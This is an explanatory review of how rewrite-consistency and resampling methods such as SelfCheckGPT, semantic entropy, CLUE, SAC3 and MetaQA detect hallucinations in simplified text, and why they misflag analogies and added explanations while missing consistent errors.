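# Rewrite-consistency checks for hallucination, and why they flag explanatory analogies

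## What is being checked when a text is simplified

Text simplification means rewriting a document so that a particular audience can follow it, such as a medical review for patients or a research paper for people outside its field. Language models can do this quickly and fluently, but they also hallucinate, meaning that they present false or unsupported content as fact. Few people have time to compare every output with the original, so researchers have built automatic detectors. One kind, the rewrite-consistency check, has a model produce several versions of a passage and treats a concept that disappears or changes between them as invented. *Hallucination or Creativity* (Argese, Lisena and Troncy, 2026) reported that a check of this kind wrongly flagged analogies and lay rephrasings in stories made from research papers. Whether such a flag is wrong depends on how faithful a simplified text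 must be to the original, and people who work on simplification disagree about that.

### Why simplification adds content

Vendeville, Ermakova and De Loor (2025), in *Resource for Error Analysis in Text Simplification*, describe simplification as removing unimportant information, adding important details such as definitions or context, and rewording the rest. What counts as important depends on the reader. To understand a document, a non-expert may need a technical detail that a language learner can do without. *Med-EASi* (2023), a dataset of medical texts, similarly separates replacement, which swaps a hard word for an easier one, from elaboration, which adds information or a definition.

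Simplifying a text often involves adding to it. For *SWiPE*, Laban, Vig and colleagues (2023) matched the introductions of English Wikipedia articles with their Simple English Wikipedia counterparts and paid editors to label the changes in about 5,000 pairs. The editors found deleted content in 76.8% of the documents and easier words in 61.7%. They also found added background in 12.9%, an added example in 2.4% and some other elaboration in 36.0%. Across the full dataset, the simplified version was longer in 26% of pairs.

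A hard idea often has no easy synonym, so the writer has to explain it. Srikanth and Li (2020), in *Elaborative Simplification*, describe a news story about scans of Egyptian mummies, some of which still have arteries. The version for young readers adds a sentence explaining that an artery is a tube that moves blood through the body. Srikanth and Li confirmed 1,299 such additions in 1,042 news articles that professional editors had simplified. The true number is higher, because an automatic filter chose the candidates and annotators judged only two-thirds of them. Many of the additions went well beyond dictionary definitions. In a story about a farmworkers' child who attends two schools a year, the editor added that switching between schools makes it harder to learn.

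Medical writers have the same habit. *PlainQAFact* (You and Guo, 2025) examined 200 plain-language summaries, mostly of Cochrane reviews (systematic reviews of medical evidence). Annotators with biomedical training classed 44% of the 2,740 sentences as added explanation, and 66% of those had nothing in the scientific abstract to verify them. These figures probably overstate how much comes from outside the research. The study selected the most readable summaries, and 512 of the 1,213 added sentences report methods or results, which the full review may well contain even where the abstract does not. Even so, several hundred of the added sentences give background or definitions, and they were all written by the people who wrote the abstracts.

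A simplified text contains at least two sorts of legitimate sentence. A restatement puts the source's content into simpler words. An added explanation helps the reader follow the source with a definition, example or piece of background that it lacks. The distinction is not sharp, and the annotators in You and Guo's study agreed on it only moderately (a kappa of 0.43, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement). Laban and colleagues got 0.83 for deletions, but between 0.05 and 0.18 for their three categories of elaboration, and 0.4 when they merged the three.

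### Four sentences about the Transformer

A constructed example makes it easier to see what a checker has to decide. Suppose that the whole source is this sentence:

> The Transformer is a language model built on attention, without recurrence or convolution.

Attention is a calculation in which a network, while working on one word, weighs the other words and draws most on those with the largest weights. Recurrence means taking in words one at a time and carrying a running summary from each to the next. (Convolution, which slides a small filter over neighbouring words, plays no further part. Strictly, the Transformer is a network design that language models use, but the looseness does no harm here.) Now suppose that a model rewrites the sentence for someone who knows no computer science:

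> S1. It does not read a sentence one word after another.
>
> S2. Earlier recurrent networks processed the words in order.
>
> S3. It is like a reader who sees the whole sentence at once and looks hardest at the words that matter.
>
> S4. Researchers at the University of Birmingham developed it.

S1 restates "without recurrence". S2 adds a true explanation. S3 is an analogy, which explains something unfamiliar (the target, here attention) through something familiar that shares relations with it (the base, here a person reading). S4 is made up. A team of mostly Google researchers introduced the Transformer in 2017.

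### Faithfulness, factuality and consistency

Faithfulness means that the source supports a text, while factuality means that the text is true of the world, whether or not the source contains the fact. Maynez, Narayan and colleagues (2020) drew this distinction in a study of news summaries, *On Faithfulness and Factuality in Abstractive Summarization*. Ji, Lee and colleagues (2022) adopted it in *Survey of Hallucination in Natural Language Generation*, noting that some researchers treat the source as the fact, which gives the two words the same meaning. Consistency between versions is how steadily a concept recurs when a model writes the same passage several times. It is measured by comparing the model's outputs with each other, not with the source or the world.

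A statement can have any one of these properties and lack the other two. Say that a model writes the Transformer passage five times.

- **Faithful only:** the source misdates the Transformer to 2007, and one version of the five repeats the date.
- **Factual only:** S2 turns up in one version of the five.
- **Consistent only:** S4 turns up in all five.

Real experiments come close to the first and last of these. In *Do LLMs Make More Mistakes If They Do Not Believe the Input* (2026), some prompts warn the model that the data may contradict common knowledge and tell it to express the claims exactly as given. An answer that follows these instructions is faithful to the data, and so is false wherever the data are false. In *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?*, Kim, Gal and colleagues (2026) asked models each question in 30 paraphrases, with several instructions and settings. For some questions,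 no variant produced a right answer, though the wrong answers did not always match word for word.

Someone checking a simplified text wants to know about faithfulness and factuality. Consistency is useful only as a clue to them.

### What literal grounding rejects

Literal grounding is the standard on which a statement is acceptable only if it appears in the source, or follows from it, as worded. The phrase comes from Argese and colleagues, who use it for the idea of fidelity behind the rewriting detector that they tried. Applied to the example, it gives results that no teacher would accept:

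| | Kind of sentence | Support in the source | True? | Literal grounding | A teacher |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| S1 | Restatement | Yes, in other words | Yes | Passes at most | Keeps it |
| S2 | Added explanation | None | Yes | Fails | Keeps it |
| S3 | Analogy | None for the reader in the comparison | Apt, as a comparison | Fails | Keeps it |
| S4 | Invention | None | No | Fails | Strikes it out |

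S1 may pass, but it follows from the source only for someone who already knows what recurrence is. The other three fail because the source doesn't support them. It doesn't contradict them either, so they are what Ji and colleagues call extrinsic hallucinations. (An intrinsic hallucination contradicts the source, as "It relies on recurrence" would.) A checker that tests only for support can't distinguish the useful background in S2 from the false credit in S4.

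The teacher asks whether a sentence is true and whether it helps the pupil understand the source. The error scheme of Vendeville and colleagues is close to this. It classes a new fact as a clarification, which is not an error, if the fact is important, and as "out-of-scope generation", which is an error, if it is unimportant. Clarifications must also be true and on topic, so S2 can qualify and S4 cannot. Argese and colleagues hold that a story may remain faithful while using analogies absent from the paper. This is a looser sense of "faithful", since the source has to support the point of the comparison but not its wording.

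Still, there is a serious argument for the literal standard, because models' additions have often been bad. Maynez and colleagues found that over 90% of the extrinsic hallucinations in their machine summaries were erroneous, so a rule that rejected them all would lose very little. *Overview of the CLEF 2025 SimpleText Task 2* (Vendeville, Bakker and colleagues, 2025) describes similar trouble in a yearly competition on simplifying scientific text. Of 36 entries in 2024, 17 added spurious whole sentences for at least a tenth of the inputs. One system, given an abstract about enlarging images, added that the methods were meant to help people with mental health problems.

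The organisers have responded strictly. The paper announcing the *CLEF 2026 SimpleText Track* has "Simplify Scientific Text (and Nothing More)" in its title, and "ungrounded injection" is one of the five error types in the 2026 detection task. *Writerslogic at the CLEF 2026 SimpleText Track* (Condrey, 2026) describes that year's top-ranked sentence-level system, which used a prompt that forbade the model to add explanations or new information. This rule may be sensible for single sentences of a medical abstract, but the competition uses Cochrane texts, the main source of the summaries in which You and Guo counted 44% of sentences as added explanation.

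Automating a literal rule can also make it more literal. For the 2025 competition, the organisers labelled a sentence spurious if more than 10% of its tokens (words or pieces of words) did not align with the source, and about 90% of the sentences received the label. If aligning means finding the same word, even S1 fails badly, because only one of its ten words, "a", occurs in the source. One sentence labelled spurious explains web cookies to a child as "special tiny helpers". It also opens with a leftover "Here's the simplified sentence", so the comparison may not be the reason for the label, but under such a rule it would have been enough.

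Human-written summaries also fail this test. Maynez and colleagues had three annotators compare 500 BBC articles with one-sentence summaries written by the articles' journalists. In 76.9% of the summaries, all three annotators marked at least one word as unsupported by the article. This was partly because the summaries were the articles' own opening sentences and could contain facts that the rest did not repeat. The annotators applied a looser standard than literal grounding, accepting paraphrases and anything a reader could infer from the article. Maynez and colleagues concluded that additions are acceptable if they improve the summary and are true to the document together with its background knowledge, but reported that the field had no consensus on this.

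### Hallucination from task to task

"Hallucination" still has no consistent definition. Kim and colleagues audited 91 papers with the word in the title and found that only 35% defined it as a confident or plausible error. Schmidtova, Calò and colleagues (2025), in *Do My Eyes Deceive Me?*, surveyed 64 studies in which people judged hallucinations and also found no consistent definition.

What counts as a hallucination depends largely on the task. In machine translation, most researchers count a translation as hallucinated when it has no connection to the original, while in summarisation unsupported content is enough. According to Ji and colleagues, tolerance for hallucination is very low in summarisation and in turning data into text, and higher in dialogue, where a system also has to keep its user engaged. Text simplification partly resembles both kinds of task, since it must convey a document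 and keep a lay reader engaged.

*A Unified Definition of Hallucination* (Liu, Gangal and colleagues, 2025) gives an example of an answer that researchers might classify differently. A model reads that Sherlock Holmes lives at 221B Baker Street. Asked where Holmes lives, it answers that he is fictional and has no real address. A summarisation researcher might call this a hallucination because it contradicts the passage, while a researcher on open-ended question answering might not, because it is true. The paper proposes that every evaluation should name its reference (what it takes as true), the part of that reference relevant to the task, and which source takes precedence when sources conflict. A text then contains a hallucination if it makes a claim that is false according to the reference. A claim that the reference cannot settle is "unknown" rather than false.

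Under this definition, the verdicts on the same four sentences depend on the choice of reference. If the reference is only the single source sentence, S2 and S4 are both unknown and neither is a hallucination, which is too lenient on S4. If the reference also includes general knowledge, S2 is true and S4 is false, which matches the teacher's judgment. If the source is instead assumed to be complete, so that anything it omits is false, S2 and S4 both fail, as they do under literal grounding.

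S3 fits less easily, because an analogy is not a plain claim about the Transformer. A test that Reiter proposes for a different problem in *Defining hallucination is not straightforward* may suit it better. Reiter would call any statement a hallucination if it leads the reader to believe something untrue, even when it is literally true. His example is a basketball report which says that one player led the Grizzlies with 18 points and that Isaiah Thomas "added 15". Thomas did score 15, but for the other team. By that test, S3 is a hallucination only if it misleads its reader about the Transformer, even though the source never mentions a person reading.

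## Running a rewrite-consistency check

Rewrite-consistency checks rest on an assumption about where errors come from. A model that has learned a fact, or has it in the source in front of it, should produce that fact nearly every time it writes the passage. Nothing holds an invented detail in place, so the next attempt will probably contain a different one or none. Testing for this takes five steps:

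1. Have a model produce n versions of the passage.
2. Extract the concepts or claims from the text under check.
3. Look for each of them in every version.
4. Compute a stability score for each.
5. Flag those that fall on the wrong side of a threshold.

The stability score of a concept c is the share of versions that contain it:

> s(c) = (1/n) × the number of versions that contain c

The hallucination score is 1 − s(c). A concept that appears in four of five versions has a stability score of 0.8 and a hallucination score of 0.2. With the threshold at a hallucination score of 0.5, the check flags any concept missing from at least half of the versions. With five versions, only six scores are possible, so moving the threshold from 0.45 to 0.6 would change nothing.

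A lower threshold catches more hallucinations but also flags more accurate sentences. Several published methods use 0.5. Many studies avoid choosing a threshold by reporting AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen hallucination gets a higher hallucination score than a randomly chosen correct answer. Random guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect detector scores 1. Other studies report AUC-PR, which summarises what share of flagged items are real hallucinations as the threshold falls. The AUC-PR for random guessing equals the share of hallucinations in the data, so an AUC-PR means little unless that share is also reported.

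### What to vary

The choice that matters most is what the model receives when it produces the versions. Suppose that a simplified text contains S1 from the Transformer example (it does not read a sentence one word after another) and the invented S4 (researchers at the University of Birmingham developed it). The figures here are illustrative, with n = 5:

| What the model receives | Versions with S1 | s(S1) | Versions with S4 | s(S4) |
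|---|---|---|---|---|
| The finished text, to rewrite | 5 | 1.0 | 5 | 1.0 |
| The source, to simplify afresh | 4 | 0.8 | 1 | 0.2 |

A model asked to rewrite a text will keep its content, so it copies the invented Birmingham line into all five versions and the line gets a perfect score. If the model is given only the source, it would have to invent the same university again to repeat the line, which might happen once. S1 keeps appearing because the source contains "without recurrence", though one version might mention only attention.

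When the model rewrites the finished text, the score mostly measures how well it copies. But this method needs neither the source nor the original prompt, so it may be the only option for someone who has just the text. The versions are also easy to match because they cover the same points in the same order.

Regenerating from the source has a different weakness, because two good versions of a passage can select different material. *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy* (Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues, 2024) rejects the idea of regenerating each sentence of a biography, because one attempt might describe the person's family and the next the person's profession. The model would look unsure of the facts when it had only varied which ones it mentioned. Simplified texts can vary even more, since a writer can choose among many examples and analogies.

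Asking a question removes that freedom. Answers to "Who developed the Transformer?" should name a developer, so they are easy to compare, and most would contradict S4. However, unless the prompt includes the source, the answers come from what the model learned in training. The check then tests factuality instead of faithfulness, and it will work badly if the source is a new research paper the model has never seen.

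### What to count, and when two versions agree

Words are the easiest unit to count. One module of *SelfCheck-Eval* (2026) counts how often each word occurs in a set of sampled answers, pooling words with very similar meanings. It represents each word as a vector, a list of numbers that reflects how people use the word, and pools two words if the cosine similarity of their vectors is at least 0.9. "Birmingham" would stand out as rare. Many of the plain words that a simplifier substitutes for technical ones would too, if other versions used different plain words.

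A sentence is a more natural unit, but it often carries several claims. *CLUE* (Wang, Bai and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of four answers to the question of who founded Apple. All four name Steve Jobs, Steve Wozniak and Ronald Wayne, but each adds different details, so a single score for an answer can't show which part is unreliable. Scoring concepts separately solves this, but it requires an extraction step in which a model can make mistakes. Fact triples, such as (Transformer, developed by, University of Birmingham), are stricter and easy to compare, but S1 doesn't fit the form well because it describes what the Transformer does not do.

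The checker then needs a rule for deciding whether a version contains the concept. String matching looks for the same words, so it would miss S1 in a version that reads "It takes in all the words at once". Embedding matching, which compares vectors for whole phrases, would probably catch that version. But it can also match a sentence with its negation, since the two share a topic and nearly all their words. Entailment is closer to the right test. Statement A entails statement B if B must be true whenever A is.

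Many methods go further and require mutual entailment, in which each statement entails the other. This can be too strict. "It takes in all the words at once" entails S1, but S1 does not entail it, because a system might avoid reading word by word in some other way. In a similar case, Farquhar and colleagues asked a model when the broadcaster BSkyB launched its digital service, and some answers gave 1 October 1998 while others gave only 1998. The date entails the year but not the reverse, so their method put the answers in separate groups and wrongly treated the model as uncertain.

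Entailment in one direction is enough to show that a version contains a concept. CLUE scores concepts this way and uses mutual entailment only to merge duplicate concepts.

### Drawing new answers to the same prompt

Most later work builds on the method in *SelfCheckGPT* (2023), in which Manakul, Liusie and Gales compared a passage with new responses to the same prompt rather than with rewrites. They had GPT-3 write a Wikipedia-style passage about a person at a temperature of 0, its most predictable setting. They then sent the same prompt 20 more times at a temperature of 1, which makes the output more random, and compared each sentence of the original passage with each of the 20 samples.

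SelfCheckGPT tests five ways of comparing a sentence with the samples: word counts, sentence embeddings, multiple-choice questions, an entailment classifier and a prompt. The prompt worked best. With this method, a model answers whether a sample supports the sentence, and "yes" scores 0, "no" scores 1 and anything else scores 0.5. The hallucination score is the average over the samples, which is 1 − s(c) with the sentence as c.

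The entailment classifier performed almost as well as the prompt, but it handles omissions differently. If a sample never mentions the point a sentence makes, the prompt method counts that sample fully against the sentence. The classifier has three possible labels (entailment, contradiction and neutral), but Manakul and colleagues drop neutral, so the score for such a sample depends on which of the other two happens to be stronger. This difference matters for simplified text, because the other versions are more likely to omit a useful addition than to contradict it.

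The main test used 238 passages containing 1,908 sentences, and annotators judged 73% of the sentences to be at least partly inaccurate. The prompt version detected these with an AUC-PR of 0.934 and the classifier with 0.925, compared with 0.730 for guessing. A harder task was to find the wholly inaccurate sentences after excluding passages that GPT-3 had made up entirely. The prompt version scored 0.532 on this task, compared with 0.297 for guessing. The harder task is more informative about simplified text, where most sentences are usually accurate.

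Manakul and colleagues also replaced the 20 samples with the opening paragraph of the person's real Wikipedia article, which turns the method into a source comparison. The score for all inaccurate sentences barely changed (0.936), but the score on the harder task rose from 0.532 to 0.653. They note that some uses of a language model have no external reference. Someone checking a simplified text can use the original as the reference, if it is still available.

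Semantic entropy, the method of Farquhar and colleagues, also resamples answers to an unchanged prompt. It targets what they call confabulations, answers that are wrong and also arbitrary, in the sense that they change with irrelevant details such as the random seed. Asked about the target of the cancer drug sotorasib, for example, a model sometimes gives the right protein variant and sometimes a wrong one, under identical instructions. The method draws ten answers, groups those that entail each other, and computes the entropy of the groups. In its simplest form this is

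> H = −Σ p ln p

where p is the share of answers in each group and the sum runs over all groups. If five answers all mean the same, H is 0. If four agree and one differs, it is about 0.50, and if all five differ it is about 1.61. Unlike a stability score, H describes the whole spread of answers to a question and not the standing of one particular claim.

Semantic entropy predicted wrong answers with an average AUROC of 0.790 across 30 combinations of models and tasks, compared with 0.691 for ordinary entropy, which treats two phrasings of the same answer as different. The answers in these tasks were about a sentence long. For longer texts, Farquhar and colleagues break the passage into claims and have a model write questions that each claim would answer. They then draw three new answers to each question and compute the entropy over those answers and the original claim. On 150 claims from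 GPT-4's biographies of 21 people, this method did better than asking the model directly whether each claim was likely to be true.

CLUE comes closest to the formula s(c), because it scores single concepts across whole versions. Wang and colleagues drew five answers to the same prompt from GPT-3.5, had the model list the concepts in each, and pooled the lists. They merged two concepts if each entailed the other with a probability above 0.99. An entailment classifier then estimated, for every concept and every answer, the probability that the answer entails the concept. The uncertainty of a concept is the average of the negative logarithms of these probabilities:

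> U(c) = −(1/N) × Σ log(probability that answer i entails c)

This penalizes absence much more heavily than a simple share does. If four answers entail a concept with a probability of 0.99 and the fifth with a probability of 0.001, the concept's stability score is 0.8, but its U(c) is about 1.39, which corresponds to a typical probability (the geometric mean) of only 0.25. In the Apple example, the three founders get an uncertainty of 0.004, while Wayne's sale of his stake, which is true but appears in only one answer, gets 7.965.

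In the main test, on three question-answering datasets, CLUE detected hallucinated concepts with an average AUROC between 0.867 and 0.881. The entailment classifier alone scored 0.661 to 0.761. However, the test counted a concept as hallucinated whenever the reference answer did not entail it, even if the concept was true. The labels also came from the classifier that CLUE uses, so the test was partly circular.

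A separate study asked crowdworkers which of two concepts, and which of two whole answers, was more relevant to a question. CLUE's scores predicted their choice between concepts in 91% of 100 cases, while SelfCheckGPT's scores predicted their choice between answers in 58%. These results are evidence about relevance rather than truth. Wang and colleagues also apply their score to story generation, where they treat high uncertainty as good because it means the stories are varied.

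### Rewording the question

Resampling fails when a model gives the same wrong answer every time. *SAC3* (Zhang, Li et al., 2023) illustrates this with the question "Is 3691 a prime number?" The model repeatedly answered no and gave false factors. When asked whether the only factors of 3691 are itself and one, it correctly answered yes.

SAC3 therefore varies the question. It prompts a model to write ten rewordings, then uses another prompt to discard any that change the meaning. The model under test answers each remaining question once. SAC3 then uses a third prompt to check whether each new question and answer together mean the same as the original pair. It compares the questions as well as the answers because "no" to "Is 3691 composite?" agrees with "yes" to "Is 3691 prime?" The hallucination score is the share of new pairs that disagree with the original. In a fuller version, a second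 model also answers the questions.

On the prime-number questions, rewording raised the AUROC from 0.659 with plain resampling to 0.994. On questions about whether a US senator from a given state had attended a given college, it rose from 0.561 to 0.997. These results are less impressive than they look because every number in the test was prime and the right answer to every senator question was no. A model could get the reworded questions right by habit, without knowing anything about the number or the senators.

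The gains on ordinary factual questions are smaller, and probably more typical. The best versions of SAC3 reached 0.880 on one dataset and 0.772 on another, compared with 0.742 and 0.705 for resampling. In a test made up only of wrong answers, adding the second model raised accuracy on the prime-number questions from 93.2% to 99.4%, but lowered it on the senator questions from 97.0% to 85.6%, because the second model often declined to answer them.

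In *Hallucinations Live in Variance*, Flouro and Chadwick (2026) also reword the prompt, but they rate a model rather than a text. To measure what they call semantic stability, they have the model answer k paraphrases of a prompt with randomness switched off, then calculate the share of answers that agree with the most common one. The model's score is the average over many prompts. Qwen3-0.6B, a small model, scored 23.8%, and 55.9% after they removed about a third of its parameters with a compression method they develop at the company SparseTech.

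In a second test, on 50 factual prompts with ten paraphrases each, the same compression lowered semantic stability from 0.440 to 0.232. This score is based on the most common answer, even if that answer is wrong. For example, the compressed model named the sun as the largest planet in six answers out of ten, which gives a stability of 0.6. Semantic stability might help someone choose a model for writing simplified texts, but it can't show which sentence of a finished text to distrust.

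In *Consistency Is the Key*, Gupta, Panicker and colleagues (2025) turn the facts in a finished text into questions. Their method, CONFACTCHECK, tags the named entities in each sentence, such as names, dates and numbers, and uses a small model to write a question that each entity answers. A language model answers each question once, at a low temperature, and another model judges whether the answer matches the text. In their example, a text lists Argentina's World Cup wins as 1978, 1986 and 2006. When asked for the years, the model gives 1978, 1986 and 2022, so the check flags only the dates in the sentence.

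Even if a fact passes, the method flags it when the model answered with low confidence, meaning that the five most likely next tokens had nearly equal probabilities. This step requires access to the model's token probabilities, which many commercial services do not provide.

Gupta and colleagues compared CONFACTCHECK with the prompt version of SelfCheckGPT on four datasets, using two models. CONFACTCHECK had the higher AUC-PR in three of the eight comparisons, tied in one and lost in four. Two of the losses were on the biographies from Manakul and colleagues' study, the only long texts in the test, where CONFACTCHECK scored 0.86 and 0.85 and SelfCheckGPT scored 0.92 and 0.90. CONFACTCHECK did better than SAC3 in all six of their comparisons.

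Asking about randomly chosen words instead of named entities changed the results by no more than 0.02, so the choice seems to have mattered little for these short factual answers. It might matter more for a simplified text. CONFACTCHECK would find nothing to ask about in S1, which contains no named entity, but it would pick out the University of Birmingham in S4.

### Rewording the claim and asking for a verdict

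Two methods do rewrite the text being checked, but they do not count what recurs. Both use metamorphic relations, an idea from software testing. A tester who does not know a program's correct output may still know how the output should change when the input changes in a known way. Similarly, a model that labels a claim true should also label a paraphrase of it true and its opposite false.

*Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models with Metamorphic Relations* (Yang, Al Mamun and colleagues, 2025) introduces MetaQA, a detector built on this idea. The model first gives a short answer to a question. It then writes several paraphrases and several negations of that answer, and judges each in a separate call as true, false or uncertain. A paraphrase judged false scores 1, as does a negation judged true. The opposite verdicts score 0, and an uncertain verdict scores 0.5. The average is the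 hallucination score, and MetaQA flags the answer if the score is 0.5 or above.

Yang and colleagues use a legal question that ChatGPT answered wrongly to show how MetaQA's rewording check differs from SelfCheckGPT's resampling. When asked the question repeatedly, ChatGPT mostly repeated the error, so SelfCheckGPT gave the answer a hallucination score of 0.1. When ChatGPT judged the reworded statements one at a time, it confirmed none of them, and MetaQA's score was 1.0. The false claim that people use about 10% of their brains scored 0.2 with SelfCheckGPT and 0.75 with MetaQA. Errors in the rewording distort MetaQA's score. In the brain example, one of the supposed negations was that 90% of the brain typically goes unused, which repeats the claim.

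Yang and colleagues chose these examples to illustrate their method, so the averages are better evidence. They are F1 scores, which combine precision (the share of flags that are right) with recall (the share of hallucinations caught). Across 1,582 questions from three datasets, MetaQA's average F1 score with GPT-4o was 0.584, compared with 0.403 for SelfCheckGPT. With the much smaller Mistral-7B, the scores were 0.435 and 0.205. Even with GPT-4o, MetaQA caught only about half of the hallucinations.

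The comparison may also be somewhat unfair to SelfCheckGPT. Yang and colleagues ran the models under test at a temperature of 0.1 and found that 0.5 worked best for SelfCheckGPT, whereas Manakul and colleagues drew their samples at 1.0. Lower temperatures make the samples more alike, and resampling depends on the samples being able to differ.

MetaQA has the model judge from memory. *MetaRAG* (Sok, Luz and Haddam, 2025) adapts the method for systems that look up documents before answering. It splits the answer into single claims, writes two or five paraphrases and as many opposites of each, and has a model compare every variant with the retrieved text. A claim's score is the average over its variants. The whole answer gets the score of its worst claim, so that one serious error isn't averaged away by many sound sentences. Because the model checks the variants against documents, MetaRAG is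 partly a source comparison.

How it scores uncertainty matters a good deal for simplified text. Suppose the retrieved text is the one-sentence source about the Transformer. It neither supports nor contradicts any variant of S4, so every verdict should be "not sure" and S4 scores exactly 0.5, as would any true addition that the source omits. The default threshold is also 0.5. Sok and colleagues state the rule as exceeding the threshold in one place and reaching it in another, so all such sentences pass under one reading and fail under the other.

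They tested 26 configurations on 67 answers about a company's internal documents, 31 of which contained hallucinations. The best F1 score was 0.94, but that configuration averaged 0.91 over five further runs. With so few answers, all from one private collection, it is hard to know whether the method would do as well elsewhere.

None of these eight methods rewrites a whole passage several times and counts what survives:

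| Method | What changes between runs | What gets a score |
|---|---|---|
| SelfCheckGPT | Nothing, the model answers the same prompt again | Each sentence |
| Semantic entropy, short answers | Nothing, the model answers the same prompt again | The question |
| Semantic entropy, long texts | Each claim becomes several questions | Each claim |
| CLUE | Nothing, the model answers the same prompt again | Each concept |
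| SAC3 | The wording of the question, and optionally the model | The answer |
| Semantic stability | The wording of the prompt | The model |
| CONFACTCHECK | Each named entity becomes a question | Each fact |
| MetaQA | The wording of the answer | The answer |
| MetaRAG | The wording of each claim | Each claim, then the answer |

SelfCheckGPT, CLUE and the short form of semantic entropy only resample. MetaQA and MetaRAG reword statements, but they judge each statement by the model's verdict, not by whether it recurs. A detector that rewrites whole passages, like the one Argese and colleagues tried, therefore needs its own test, because the published scores for these other methods are weak evidence of how well it works.

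### How many versions, and at what cost

A few versions give most of the benefit. When Manakul and colleagues cut their samples from 20 to 4, the correlation between SelfCheckGPT's passage scores and the annotators' judgments fell only from 0.783 to 0.765. Zhang and colleagues found that the gains from extra rewordings faded after about five, and they suggest using two to four. Yang and colleagues recommend about ten variants for MetaQA. Using few versions also limits the precision of a count such as s(c). With four versions, a single chance omission changes the score by 0.25.

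Checking claims against the versions often takes more model calls than generating the versions. Suppose a simplified text contains 20 claims and the checker uses five versions, with one call for each comparison. Writing the versions takes five calls and looking for the claims in them takes 100, not counting extraction. Comparing the 20 claims directly with the source would take 20 calls.

Checking takes many tokens even for short answers. Yang and colleagues found that answering a question with GPT-3.5 took about 101 tokens on average, while MetaQA used about 1,604 and SelfCheckGPT about 1,813. For the same number of versions, SAC3 with its second model needs three times as many answers as plain resampling, plus the calls that write the rewordings and compare the results.

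CONFACTCHECK saves calls by asking about each fact only once. When Gupta and colleagues timed it on one model, it averaged 3.8 calls and 9.5 seconds per question, while the prompt version of SelfCheckGPT took 20 samples and 13.4 seconds. This advantage would shrink for a long text because the number of calls grows with the number of facts.

Checks that use more compute are not reliably better. *OpenHalDet* (Li, Fang and colleagues, 2026) ran 16 detectors on 17 datasets under the same conditions, with five samples for each method that needs them. In its analysis of compute use, the methods that generate repeatedly consistently used the most, and on some tasks lighter methods that use the token probabilities of a single answer did about as well. One dataset consists of news summaries, which are closer to simplified text than trivia questions are. On these, the entailment version of SelfCheckGPT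 had an AUROC between 0.59 and 0.70, depending on which of four models wrote the summaries. Semantic entropy scored between 0.52 and 0.56, barely better than guessing.

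## What a stability score does and does not show

Treating a low stability score as a sign of invention and a high one as a sign of support involves two separate inferences. Both rest on how a language model chooses its next word. Manakul and colleagues illustrate this with two unfinished sentences. After "Lionel Messi is a", a model gives a high probability to "footballer" because the name appeared many times in its training data. After "John Smith is a", many professions are about equally likely, so the model's answers will differ from one sample to the next.

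Either inference can fail, and the value of the check depends on how often each does. Suppose a simplified text makes 100 claims, ten of them invented. Across rewrites, a fifth of the supported claims vary enough for the check to flag them, and half of the invented ones stay stable enough to pass. The check then flags 18 supported claims and 5 invented ones, so only 22% of its flags are right. Of the 77 claims that pass, 5 are invented, so a high score lowers the risk of invention only from 10% to 6.5%. These rates are made up, but several of the measured ones below are no better.

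The reasoning works best for confabulations, the arbitrary errors that semantic entropy targets. Farquhar and colleagues distinguish these from errors learned from false training data, false answers given in pursuit of a reward, and systematic failures of reasoning, all of which can recur in every sample. Farquhar acknowledged this limit in a University of Oxford (2024) announcement of the method: "If an LLM makes consistent mistakes, this new method won't catch that."

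### False claims that stay the same

*Too Consistent to Detect* (Tan, Sun and colleagues, 2025) defines a self-consistent error as a wrong answer whose meaning the model repeats in all of 15 further samples. They tested semantic entropy on four models, using science and trivia questions. Its AUROC was between 0.82 and 0.92 for wrong answers that varied between samples, but between 0.36 and 0.54 for self-consistent errors, which is about as good as guessing or worse.

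The second result follows largely from the definition, since answers that all mean the same have an entropy of zero. The score can fall below 0.5 because some correct answers vary and so look more suspicious than the errors. The frequency of such errors is more informative. On the science questions, errors that varied became much rarer as models grew, while the number of self-consistent errors stayed level or rose slightly. A larger model therefore makes fewer mistakes, but resampling can detect a smaller share of them. However, Tan and colleagues sampled at a temperature of 0.5, and some of the self-consistent errors might have varied at a higher temperature.

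Reasoning before answering seems to have a similar effect. Althoubi (2026), in *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices*, compared two sizes of the model Qwen3 with themselves, switching only their reasoning mode on or off. Each version answered every question eight times, on five benchmarks of mathematics and multiple-choice questions. For each question with at least two wrong answers, Althoubi calculated the probability that two of them, drawn at random, are the same:

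> C = Σ nₐ(nₐ − 1) / [n(n − 1)]

Here n is the number of wrong answers and nₐ is the number that give wrong answer a. If four answers are wrong and three of them agree, C is (3 × 2)/(4 × 3), or 0.5. Reasoning raised the average C in all ten comparisons, by a median of 0.133. The increase remained when Althoubi counted only questions that both modes had got wrong at least twice. Reasoning also made errors rarer, reducing the share of questions on which fewer than half of the answers were right from 36.9% to 13.6%.

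Althoubi also cites a result by Ding, in which GPT-4.1 was wrong 48% of the time on hard science questions even when its agreement score was above 0.8. That figure is less reliable because it comes from runs that students did as coursework without logging the exact model version.

Semantic entropy has also done badly on newer models. Pawar, Ramanayake and colleagues (2026) found in *From Tokens to Semantics* that its standard form had an AUROC between 0.48 and 0.62 with GPT-5.4 across seven benchmarks. All the sampled answers fell into one meaning group for 39% to 99% of the questions that led to hallucinations, depending on the benchmark.

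Part of this apparent agreement came from the grouping. Pawar and colleagues grouped answers with similar enough embeddings, and a different figure or name may barely change an embedding. The 99% came from a set of financial summaries full of similar company names and nearby figures. With GPT-5.4, standard semantic entropy scored 0.492 on this set, while a variant that keeps the exact degree of similarity between answers scored 0.750, so the answers must have differed in ways the grouping didn't capture. A high stability score can therefore mean that the matching rule is too coarse to detect a change.

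Most of these tests ask a model to answer from memory, whereas a simplifier has the source in its prompt. *When Stability Fails* comes closer to that situation. In *When Stability Fails* (2026), three models had to select the genes that met a statistical threshold, with the same input each time. Their selections hardly changed between runs, yet some shared no genes at all with those that DESeq2, a statistical program for such data, had identified. (Some of these selections may have been empty.)

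Choosing a more consistent model may not reduce mistakes. *The Consistency Dilemma in LLMs* (2026) examined 440 pairings of a model with a medical concept. The more consistent models were more vulnerable to a set of known medical mistakes, after controlling for medical knowledge. Within a single model, consistency on a concept did not predict vulnerability on that concept.

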